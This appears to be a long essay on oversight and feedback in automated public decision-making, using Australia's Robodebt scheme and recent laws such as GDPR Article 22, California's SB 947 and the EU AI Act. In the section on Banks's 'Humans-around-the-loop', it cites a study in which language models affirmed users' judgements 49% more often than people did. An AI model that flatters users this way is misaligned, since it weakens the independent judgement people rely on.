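Beer called the alarm channel "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. In the early 1970s he designed one for Chile's state-owned factories. Software alerted the factory first when it found unusual figures, and if the factory didn't fix the problem within a set time, the alert went up a level. The coup of 1973 ended the project before anyone could tell how well it worked. Beer's model is useful as a checklist for finding what an organisation lacks, but there is little evidence that organisations built on it do better than others.

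Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, applies related ideas to accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson argues that safety depends on a control structure in which people and machines at each level send instructions down and receive feedback from below. Everyone who gives instructions relies on a mental model of what is happening at the levels below. Even if no part breaks, missing, late or false feedback can lead to an accident by leaving someone with a mental model that no longer matches reality. A pilot with a faulty altimeter may fly into a hill while following every procedure. Leveson investigates accidents by asking why each instruction seemed right to the person who gave it.

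In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes accountability sinks, structures that stop the people affected by a decision from influencing the system that made it and keep the people at the top ignorant. A passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight can shout at the gate attendant, but the attendant didn't set the overbooking policy and can't reach anyone who did. Compensation can be part of the sink. If the airline pays everyone who complains and never counts the payments, some passengers get their money back but the policy stays the same.

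### How Robodebt turned a year's wages into a debt

Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme, had all these faults. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, launched it as a pilot in 2015 to recover overpayments from people who had under-reported their wages. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits law and policy.

Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but employers reported wages to the tax office by the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software divided the reported wages equally among the fortnights. The software then compared the result with what the person had declared.

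A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$550 |
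| Benefit due on her real earnings | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her averaged earnings | None claimed | A$125 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$425 |

She declared everything correctly and owed nothing. Averaging produced a debt of 13 × A$425 = A$5,525, and the scheme could add a 10% penalty.

Under Robodebt, a recipient could avoid a debt by going online and proving what they had earned, sometimes as much as five years earlier. Before the scheme, compliance officers had examined the file and could ask the employer. Robodebt left that work to the recipient, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from the later public inquiry's report compiled by the campaign group Self Employed Australia.

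DHS had seldom averaged wages before Robodebt, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady. Robodebt averaged wages by default, for people whose income was rarely steady. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* recounts that the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed DSS data for the inquiry and found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones. Whiteford notes in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

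### What the departments knew at the start

In 2014 a DSS lawyer advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. That same year, DHS analysed averaged debts and found that just over 95% differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. The Attorney-General's Department reports both in its *Summary of the report* (2023), which it prepared on the day the inquiry reported.

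The departments were under strong pressure to find savings, and the minister had made that aim public. When DSS objected that averaging would require a change in the law, DHS removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its brief. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 said there would be no change in how officials assessed income, and the committee approved it. Eleven years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DHS manager had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officials while they were preparing the proposal.

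Leveson's question is easy to answer about any cabinet member who knew only what was in the proposal. Approving the scheme looked right to them because somebody had taken out the main reason to reject it.

Feedback was no better after launch. Managers judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much it saved. The invented worker's A$5,525 would have counted as a saving, so raising more false debts made the scheme look more successful. The pilot had suggested that about 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff raised concerns throughout 2016, but extracts collected by Self Employed Australia show that briefings to the minister left those concerns out.

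### Why 424 rulings changed nothing

People who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that decided the case afresh on the evidence. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that the averaging behind one such debt was unlawful. He ruled the same way in four more cases that year.

Other tribunal members also rejected averaged debts. According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the government services minister told Parliament of 424 such cases, while The Canberra Times puts the number at 431. In a further 114 cases the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the law that might have ruled it out. On either count, DHS lost about 79% of these cases.

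Each ruling bound DHS only in the case it decided. DHS could have appealed if it disagreed with the tribunal, or changed the scheme if it agreed, but it did neither and continued to average other people's wages.

The tribunal's procedures made this easy. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* describes how, at the first tier, hearings were private, the claimant was the only party present, and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions. Another claimant with the same kind of debt therefore couldn't learn that Carney had found it unlawful. An appeal by DHS would have moved the argument to the second tier and made it public.

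The official who ran DHS's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had never read Carney's key ruling. She said the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and a branch of 400 people couldn't read them all, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*. Reading them all closely would have added a lot of work to the branch's other duties, but spending five minutes on each to note who won and on what ground would have taken about 1,080 hours a year, or roughly two-thirds of one full-time job. Nobody had that job, and the inquiry found that neither department had any system for reviewing tribunal decisions together or bringing important ones to senior officials.

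A better filing system might still not have been enough, because some warnings did reach the top. By May 2017, DHS's chief lawyer had a summary that included Carney's ruling. In July a leading barrister criticised the scheme's legality at a conference, and the chief lawyer emailed a summary to the head of the department that evening. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the inquiry concluded that the lawyer didn't recommend outside legal advice because she knew her superiors didn't want it. (The National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared both officials of corrupt conduct.)

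The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, might have got the complaints through to those who set the rules. But when the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, a deputy head of DSS intentionally misled the office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this was corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and DHS continued it. The false feedback did more damage than silence would have, because officials then told a new minister that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's accuracy.

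Carney published his criticism in a journal in 2018, after the tribunal had not renewed his appointment. The inquiry found too little evidence to conclude that the non-renewal was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. His article helped prompt DSS to ask a law firm for advice. The firm's draft advice, in August 2018, concluded that averaging was not permitted, but DSS paid the invoice and never had the draft finalised.

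The scheme ended only after recipients went to court. In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and DHS recalculated it five days later. The inquiry found that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. A second recipient sued in June, and in September the government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised that the averaging process didn't comply with the law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

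The government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Several people with alleged debts died by suicide. The inquiry found that these deaths did not lead either department to review how it raised debts, though the departments may have reviewed those people's files.

Even if all 424 successful appeals came from different people who later got refunds, those people were only about one in 900 of everyone the government repaid. The tribunal ruled for them, but DHS's handling of its rulings created an accountability sink for everyone else.

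### The Ombudsman's study of four agencies

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for systems to bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, publication of first-tier decisions with wider implications, and better ways for front-line staff to give feedback.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) then examined how well agencies were learning from appeals. Investigators requested documents from four agencies and held 14 interviews, mostly with operational staff. The agencies handle workers' compensation (Comcare), immigration (the Department of Home Affairs), disability support (the National Disability Insurance Agency, or NDIA) and benefits (Services Australia, the successor to DHS). Together they accounted for almost 96% of the tribunal's new cases between July 2023 and May 2024.

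All four agencies shared some lessons from tribunal decisions, but often only among their lawyers, and they rarely brought test cases. None paid much attention to cases that it settled before a decision, even though about three-quarters of Comcare's cases and of the NDIA's planning cases end that way. Up to 81% of second-tier benefits cases also settled, and Services Australia couldn't show why. Its staff suggested that claimants got better explanations and advice at that stage.

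Settlements can make an agency look much better than it is. Suppose 400 people appeal. The agency cancels the debt in its 300 weakest cases and wins 90 of the 100 that go to a decision. It can report that it wins 90% of decided cases, even though 310 of the 400 people who appealed, or 78%, got what they wanted.

The Ombudsman considered Comcare the best of the four. Comcare sets yearly targets, sends a committee monthly reports and keeps a register of lessons, and it credits this approach with cutting its open cases from 805 to 397 in three and a half years. The drop shows that Comcare is resolving disputes faster, but not that it makes fewer bad decisions. One of its targets is the share of cases with a successful outcome, which an agency could also raise by settling every case it expected to lose. The Ombudsman warns generally that staff may manipulate a measure once it becomes a target.

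The study ends with three recommendations. Agencies should publish a commitment to learning from appeals, with concrete steps. They should train staff to use the powers of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. They should also report trends, including settlements, to senior executives every quarter and set measurable goals for improvement. These recommendations are sensible, but the quarterly reports would stay inside the agency. DHS's executives already had much of the information they needed to question Robodebt, and outsiders could not see that they had it.

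### When an agency thinks the tribunal is wrong

A new dispute over income apportionment tested these ideas before the Ombudsman had published the study. The government had used this method for benefits until 2020. When a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, officials split the pay between the fortnights by the number of days in each, without knowing which days the person had worked. In August 2024 a decision by the tribunal cast doubt on how DSS was recalculating the affected debts. In October DSS announced that it would continue to follow its own reading of the law.

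DSS at least disagreed in public this time, which gave claimants and their lawyers something to contest. But DSS can't settle what the law means by announcing its view. In late 2025 Parliament retrospectively validated the old method and set up payments for some of the people affected. Parliament had the authority to do this, but doing so took away an argument claimants might have won.

The wider reforms have progressed, at least formally. By November 2024 the government counted the recommendations on staff feedback and on publishing significant first-tier decisions as implemented, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024). Services Australia was still working on its system for bringing important rulings to senior officials. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the reforms to budget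 proposals and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman were in place. The government has also revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors the appeals system, and the Council's *Social Security Issues Paper* is part of its inquiry into benefits. It is not yet clear whether someone who raised a warning like Carney's would now get an answer.

### A channel for the benefits agency

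The benefits agency could start by recording the grounds for each appeal and whether the decision changed, including through a settlement. The evaluation unit should classify the appeals, because the teams whose decisions are in dispute have a reason to file awkward cases under "other".

| Ground of appeal | Appeals | Decision changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer filed two months' wages as one | 60 | 42 | 70% |
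| Wrong household or rent details | 180 | 36 | 20% |
| Missing or late documents | 240 | 48 | 20% |
| Other | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Total | 540 | 138 | 26% |

The top row shows that the agency has a serious problem with one kind of payroll record, which a committee that saw only the 26% might mistake for modest inaccuracy.

The agency also needs a trigger, so that nobody has to decide whether a pattern is worth mentioning. It could check each ground after every ten appeals and open an inquiry if claimants had won five or more. If claimants' true win rate on a ground is 70%, a check has a 95% chance of triggering an inquiry, and with 60 appeals a year the first check comes after about two months. At the usual rate of 20%, a check has about a 3% chance of triggering one. The other three grounds would cause one or two false alarms a year, which is tolerable if the trigger starts an inquiry and doesn't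 automatically stop the model. If the first ten Robodebt rulings on averaging had gone like the rest, there is about a 99% chance that this rule would have triggered an inquiry.

Counting complaints and appeals isn't enough when the objection is to the rule itself. Carney's first ruling was one decision among thousands, and it mattered because of its reasoning. Any ruling that the agency's method is unlawful should therefore go to the committee at once. The committee should have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to appeal or change the method, and should suspend collection of similar debts in the meantime. It must not be able to pay the winner and keep using the method, as DHS did.

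If the agency believes the tribunal is wrong, it should find a clear test case and argue it properly. The Australian Taxation Office has run a programme for such cases since the mid-1990s, and pays taxpayers' reasonable legal costs when a case could settle an uncertain point of tax law. Australia's new tribunal also has a panel for significant issues, and other members must take its decisions into account. A test case costs money, but without one the agency would have to argue the same point many times against people who mostly have no lawyer.

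Appeals are expensive, and *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* acknowledges influential American studies that concluded court review of mass decisions costs more than it is worth. Whether that is true depends heavily on what the agency does after an appeal. An appeal that costs €2,000 and cancels one wrong debt of €800 looks like poor value, but if it also prevents 100 similar debts, it stops the agency from wrongly collecting another €80,000.

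The agency should publish the table every quarter, along with each trigger and what the committee did about it. This protects against a failure that coding can't fix, which is senior people knowing about a problem they would rather ignore. A claimant, a journalist or a member of parliament could see that 70% of one kind of appeal had succeeded and ask why the agency hadn't changed anything.

### Staff who warn, and the people around them

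Staff can often see a fault long before anyone wins an appeal. In January 2017 a worker told a journalist that Robodebt was producing incorrect debts and listed the causes, which included counting the same income twice when the system misidentified an employer. The worker also said that staff weren't allowed to check the results against evidence people had already provided. The responsible minister dictated a reply in less than 15 minutes, and it didn't address the incorrect debts.

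An investigator at the benefits agency should be able to write to the evaluation unit without a manager's permission and get a written answer within, say, two weeks. The unit should keep the sender's name from line managers, and the agency should treat retaliation as misconduct. If several investigators report the same fault, or the unit doesn't answer in time, the warning should go to the committee automatically, as Beer's alerts did. Most warnings will concern small things and some will be wrong, but the agency still has to answer them, because staff who hear nothing back will stop writing.

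Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight also depends on relationships among the people around a system, so formal roles like these aren't enough. Professionals develop their judgement partly by talking to one another, and a confident-looking score may discourage them from asking a colleague. Chatbots may make this worse. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. Banks also wants professionals to work closely with the developers of the systems they use, and counts professionals' relationships with the people they make decisions about as part of oversight.

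Banks doesn't test this theory, but it fits the payroll example well. An investigator working alone sees only 18 of the 900 errors. Ten who discuss odd cases over lunch have seen 180 between them, and a developer at the same table could find the other 720 that afternoon. The theory also fits Robodebt, where DHS was reluctant to share information about the proposal with DSS. But good relationships can make people less willing to embarrass one another, so the agency needs the trigger as well as informal conversations.

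### Who doesn't complain

People who complain or appeal are a biased sample of those a system harms, because they know that something is wrong, believe that objecting will help and have the time to do it. Suppose an agency has wrongly demanded money from 300 people with steady wages and 600 with irregular wages. One in five of the steady earners appeals, but only one in 20 of the irregular earners does, perhaps because they work shifts and no longer have their payslips. The agency receives 60 appeals from steady earners and 30 from irregular earners, and might conclude that its errors affect steady earners more.

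To correct for this, it has to check some debts that nobody has disputed. If it reinvestigates debts picked at random, it can estimate what share of people with wrong debts appeal in each group. Each appeal from a steady earner then represents five wrong debts, and each appeal from an irregular earner represents 20, which gives the true totals of 300 and 600.

Weighting appeals cannot account for people who never appeal, such as claimants who don't know the agency has underpaid them. Only a random audit sample can find them. Complaints can also rise when errors have not, for example after a television report. The agency should therefore use random checks to estimate how common a problem is, and complaints to find out what is causing it. Claimants often know things that no auditor would think to look for, like how a particular payroll program records their wages.

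The agency can make the sample less biased by making it easier to object. It can explain in the first letter how it calculated the debt, accept objections by phone and pay for independent advice. It should also regularly ask legal clinics and charities what problems they are seeing, because these groups meet people who would never write to the agency. Some of those people will already have paid a debt they didn't owe, because they had thrown away the payslips that would have disproved it.

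## What the law requires of case review and of system-level oversight

Unless the law requires audits, appeal triggers and warning channels, an agency can drop them when money gets tight. Most legal duties on automated decisions concern single cases. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this approach to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Duties that cover whole systems are newer, and the EU has postponed most of its own.

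### Article 22 and the Uber fine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR lists refusing an online loan application as an example of a similarly significant one. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

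The rule covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by adding a person, and regulators have had to define what that person must do. EU data protection authorities decided in 2017 that "a token review" doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bureau therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because a bank clerk makes the final decision.

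In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the rule and telling drivers too little about it. Between 2018 and 2022, software deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged them for suspected fraud or when their ratings fell too low (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). Drivers lost their Uber income immediately, and those with persistently low ratings lost it for good. The complaint came from more than 170 drivers in France, and *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, reports a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber is appealing, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The Dutch authority says the conduct has stopped.

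The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's yearly turnover, enough to make other companies have a person review their software's decisions. But if passengers gave lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents, a reviewer who only checked whether a driver's average was below the cut-off would miss the bias. A more thoughtful reviewer might reinstate a few drivers, but Article 22 doesn't require anyone to find out whether the cut-off removes bad drivers or merely unpopular ones.

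The benefits agency can comply with Article 22 fairly easily. An investigator reads the care worker's payslips before ruling on her claim, so the ruling isn't solely automated. Lawyers could argue over whether the flag was itself a solely automated decision, since no person chose it and it delayed her claim by five weeks. But even if she won, Article 22 wouldn't require the agency to find out that it wrongly flags group B twice as often as group A. Article 35 of the GDPR comes closer to requiring this, because it requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, including whether the use is necessary and proportionate to its purposes. But an agency can complete the assessment before it has any results, and needn't measure outcomes afterwards.

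In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 of the GDPR into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU were still negotiating the GDPR changes in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Britain's new rule and an old duty to inquire

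Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may generally make significant decisions without human involvement, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. If no human was meaningfully involved, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires the organisation to tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling.

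Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this leaves out decisions in which an official seriously considers a machine's recommendation and then follows it. A claimant can use Article 22C if software refuses her claim, but not if an official refuses it after considering the same software's advice, though she may then have an ordinary right of appeal.

Huq thinks an older rule can fill the gap. In the 1970s an education minister ordered the council in Tameside, in northern England, to carry out a plan to replace its grammar schools. Teachers had threatened not to help select pupils for those schools, and the minister doubted that the council could finish the selection in time. But the minister hadn't found out whether the council could manage without the teachers. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock's test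 was whether a decision-maker had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq argues that when an official relies heavily on AI, those steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case.

If courts accept this, an official who stopped someone's benefit because of a high score would need to know how often high scores are wrong. The benefits agency would have to produce the 54% figure, and one claimant's lawsuit could bring out evidence about the whole system.

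However, the duty is weak. Courts step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, and an agency that had read its vendor's accuracy report might well meet that standard. Paul Craig, whose textbook on administrative law Huq discusses, doubts that the standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny when fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the standard can adapt, because the more an official relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes.

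Craig's worry is hard to dismiss because the cases Huq cites concerned schools, the reburial of Richard III and immigration, and a judge who followed them closely could accept very limited inquiries about software. Even a claimant who won would overturn only the decision in her own case, as happened with the successful Robodebt appellants.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the software's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's September 2026 report: "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to act on their own judgement. The committee also recommends an AI bill, approval of high-risk systems before anyone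 uses them, and an independent oversight body with statutory powers. The government doesn't have to accept these recommendations. If it did, an approval body could question why a system exists, which a reviewer under Article 22C has no power to do.

### Corroboration in California

California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate its output. The employer may not use output that this person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must then give the employee a written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), doesn't define "primarily". But once someone shows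 that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it either didn't primarily rely on it or followed the rules.

The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse worker's faulty scanner records two idle hours a day. The software recommends dismissal, and the manager opens the scanner log, finds the idle hours and confirms the recommendation. An earlier draft would have prevented this by requiring an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers also removed workers' own right to sue and dropped the word "deactivation" from the main rule. The corroboration rule does not cover hiring, pay or shift allocation. A union contract can waive the law on certain conditions, and some aerospace and defence work is exempt.

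The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $40 an hour, it costs $80. An employer considering only this penalty therefore saves money by skipping reviews if it expects to be penalized for fewer than 16% of those it skips. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping riskier for a large employer.

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a critical blog post, compares SB 947 with Amazon's earlier practice. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its tracking system generated warnings and dismissals without supervisors' input. Amazon later replied that supervisors could override it. One Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 full-time workers dismissed about 300 of them for inefficiency in roughly a year. Under a law like SB 947, an employer that relied primarily on such a system would have to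 review each dismissal and send a notice for each, but nobody would have to ask whether idle scanner time identifies bad workers. In 2021 Amazon changed the measure by averaging idle time over a longer period, which someone reviewing a single dismissal could not have done.

### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, including those that public bodies use to grant or reclaim benefits and those that banks use to score borrowers. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

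| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Look for risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and test against measures set in advance | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | The same |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers with authority and support; monitor the system; suspend it and report if it endangers health, safety or rights | The same |
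| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Assess the effects on people's rights before first use, including oversight and complaints | December 2027 |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | August 2026 on paper |

The first four were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July, days before the deadline. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they were postponed because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

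Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the amendment didn't postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the article as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But providers monitor a system under Article 72 to show that it still meets requirements such as those in Articles 9 and 14, which don't apply yet. The Commission also has until September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. It is unclear what a provider could breach before then.

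Many existing systems have even longer to comply. Under the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already in use when the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore run an old credit model indefinitely without ever having to comply. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. The benefits agency therefore has an incentive not to redesign its model to find underpayments, because doing so might bring its duties forward by more than two years.

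When the duties apply, they will cover much of what a good oversight committee needs, but they won't require anyone to compare the system's results with the agency's purpose. Article 9 requires tests suited to the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends. For the benefits model, that might be ranking claims by their risk of overpayment. The model could do this well while the agency failed to pay people what they are owed. Article 27 requires the agency to assess who might be harmed and how it would respond, but before first use, when there are no results. The agency must update the assessment if the facts in it change, but doesn't have to measure whether the system did any good.

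The amendment removes one obstacle to measuring harm by allowing deployers to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, with safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. If groups A and B were ethnic groups, the agency would have a legal basis for comparing their rates of wrong flags, though the provision explicitly does not require anyone to do so.

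The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing a year's wages by 26.

### Platforms, Canadian departments and American agencies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making would cover a calculation like Robodebt's if a federal department used it to help make decisions about people. The directive applies to fixed rules as well as machine learning. Departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, and publish the result. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also monitor outcomes on a schedule and publish information on how well the system meets the programme's objectives. This last duty is close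 to the comparison a benefits agency needs. But the directive does not require departments to stop using a system that misses its objectives, and a department could describe its own results generously.

In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices. They must test a system before use, write an impact assessment that includes the system's purpose and expected benefit, obtain an independent review, monitor performance, train staff and offer appeals. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The duty to stop applies only when a required practice is missing, so an agency could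 follow them all and still keep a system that achieves nothing.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes the most developed approach to aggregate harm. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services, including recommender and moderation software, create systemic risks to things like fundamental rights, elections and users' well-being. They must then take effective steps to reduce those risks. An independent auditor, paid by the platform, checks compliance every year. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to report that it has adopted them or to explain why it hasn't and what it will do instead. According to the recitals of the AI Act's amendment, AI built into these platforms is to be examined first through the DSA's assessments and audits.

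The DSA would require the company behind the recommender discussed earlier to examine users' well-being, even if its revenue was good. The company would still choose how to measure well-being and would know its auditor hoped to be hired again, so Klonick's worry about compliance theatre applies too.

| Rules | Must anyone compare results with the purpose? | Must anyone act on the answer? |
|---|---|---|
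| GDPR Article 22, UK Article 22C, SB 947 | No | Only in the case under review |
| EU AI Act | With the provider's intended use and the Act's requirements | Yes, if the system breaks the requirements or endangers people |
| DSA | With a list of public harms, every year | Yes, though a platform can reject an auditor's advice and explain why |
| Canada's directive | Yes, with the programme's objectives | No explicit duty to stop a system that misses them |
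| US memorandum | Partly; agencies state the expected benefit and monitor performance | Yes, if a required practice is missing and nobody waives it |

None of the requirements in the table would force the benefits agency to notice that its investigations cost more than they recover and then decide whether to continue. Legislators may have good reason to leave this out. A court or regulator can check whether an agency carried out an assessment much more easily than it can judge whether a welfare policy is worth its cost, and that judgement usually belongs to ministers and parliaments. It would still belong to them if the law required the agency to publish its investigation costs alongside the amounts recovered, and a named person to respond by a set date.

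### A checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor

Official guidance can go further than the law. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for EU institutions, includes realistic time limits and workload quotas for reviewers, the sort of conditions that Poland's job advisers lacked. Several items concern the whole system more than individual cases. Operators should be able to halt it without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic problem. After a failure, the institution should look for the root cause instead of a scapegoat, and when it updates the system, it should reconsider how people oversee it.

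The checklist also suggests measuring oversight, for instance by counting overrides. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a very low override rate could mean the system is excellent or that reviewers trust it too much. Planting false outputs, another item on the checklist, would help distinguish these two explanations.

The EDPS gives the example of an audit that samples 10% of decision logs, including favourable and unfavourable decisions. At the benefits agency, that would mean 20,000 logs a year. An auditor reading them could see whether investigators gave reasons, but couldn't find overpayments in unopened claims, as the random audit described earlier could.

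The EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance. It warns that oversight is no "silver bullet" and that a system that often needs humans to step in shouldn't be in use. No item on the checklist covers whether the system achieves the institution's purpose for it, so an institution could satisfy every item with a system that has no benefit.

### Paperwork, and what it is good for

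Critics think that many of these duties mainly help organisations manage their own legal risk. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that the law treats the overseer as a final decision-maker, a system operator or an input in a supply chain. Each role gives organisations a different way to balance compliance, efficiency and liability, which is why Goldenfein calls oversight rules a "managerial instrument". A company might, for example, pay a contractor to supply reviewers, buying human involvement as it would any other service.

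SmarterArticles also cites two older ideas, starting with Ben Wagner's "quasi-automation", in which a person rubber-stamps automated decisions and so takes them outside rules written for full automation. The second is Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone", which describes a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the Detroit detective did. A lawyer who represents employers made a different complaint, telling the Guardian that California's new laws impose too many procedural requirements for each tool.

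The critics are right that a signature proves little, but human oversight did bring improvement in the cases of the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County and the recruiters in the Copenhagen research. Goldenfein therefore goes too far in saying that studies consistently find none. So a duty to provide a competent reviewer with enough time can help people, even though a duty to provide just any reviewer may not.

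Individuals would also lose a lot if these duties disappeared. An Uber driver whose account is deactivated on a Friday night needs a person who can restore it, which a yearly report on the rating system can't do. Under SB 947, a dismissed worker will at least learn that software played the main part. In a Dutch survey cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention, and so wouldn't know to ask for it.

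Outsiders can also use records made for compliance. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documents through the authorities that enforce the Act when they need them for their work. An equality commission that received the benefits agency's figures for groups A and B could challenge the gap even if the agency had done nothing about it. The commission would learn almost nothing from a file that held only training certificates and signed reviews.

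So it would make more sense to change what organisations must record than to abolish the duty to keep records. The Article 27 assessment already has to describe how the agency will use the system, whom it affects and who oversees it. Perhaps one more page would be needed for the agency's written objective, including its comparison with the old rules and its date for judging failure. A regulator could then ask the agency head every year for the result and the decision that followed.

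## Pipelines run by AI agents, and AI used to oversee them

Most of these laws depend on being able to identify who made a decision. That gets harder when an organisation gives the work to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that plans its own steps and carries them out with other software. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future if they run on cheap models. American regulators left agents out of their revised bank guidance, and Gaube and colleagues think systems that act on their own over many steps will need new forms of oversight.

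### Forty steps and no decision

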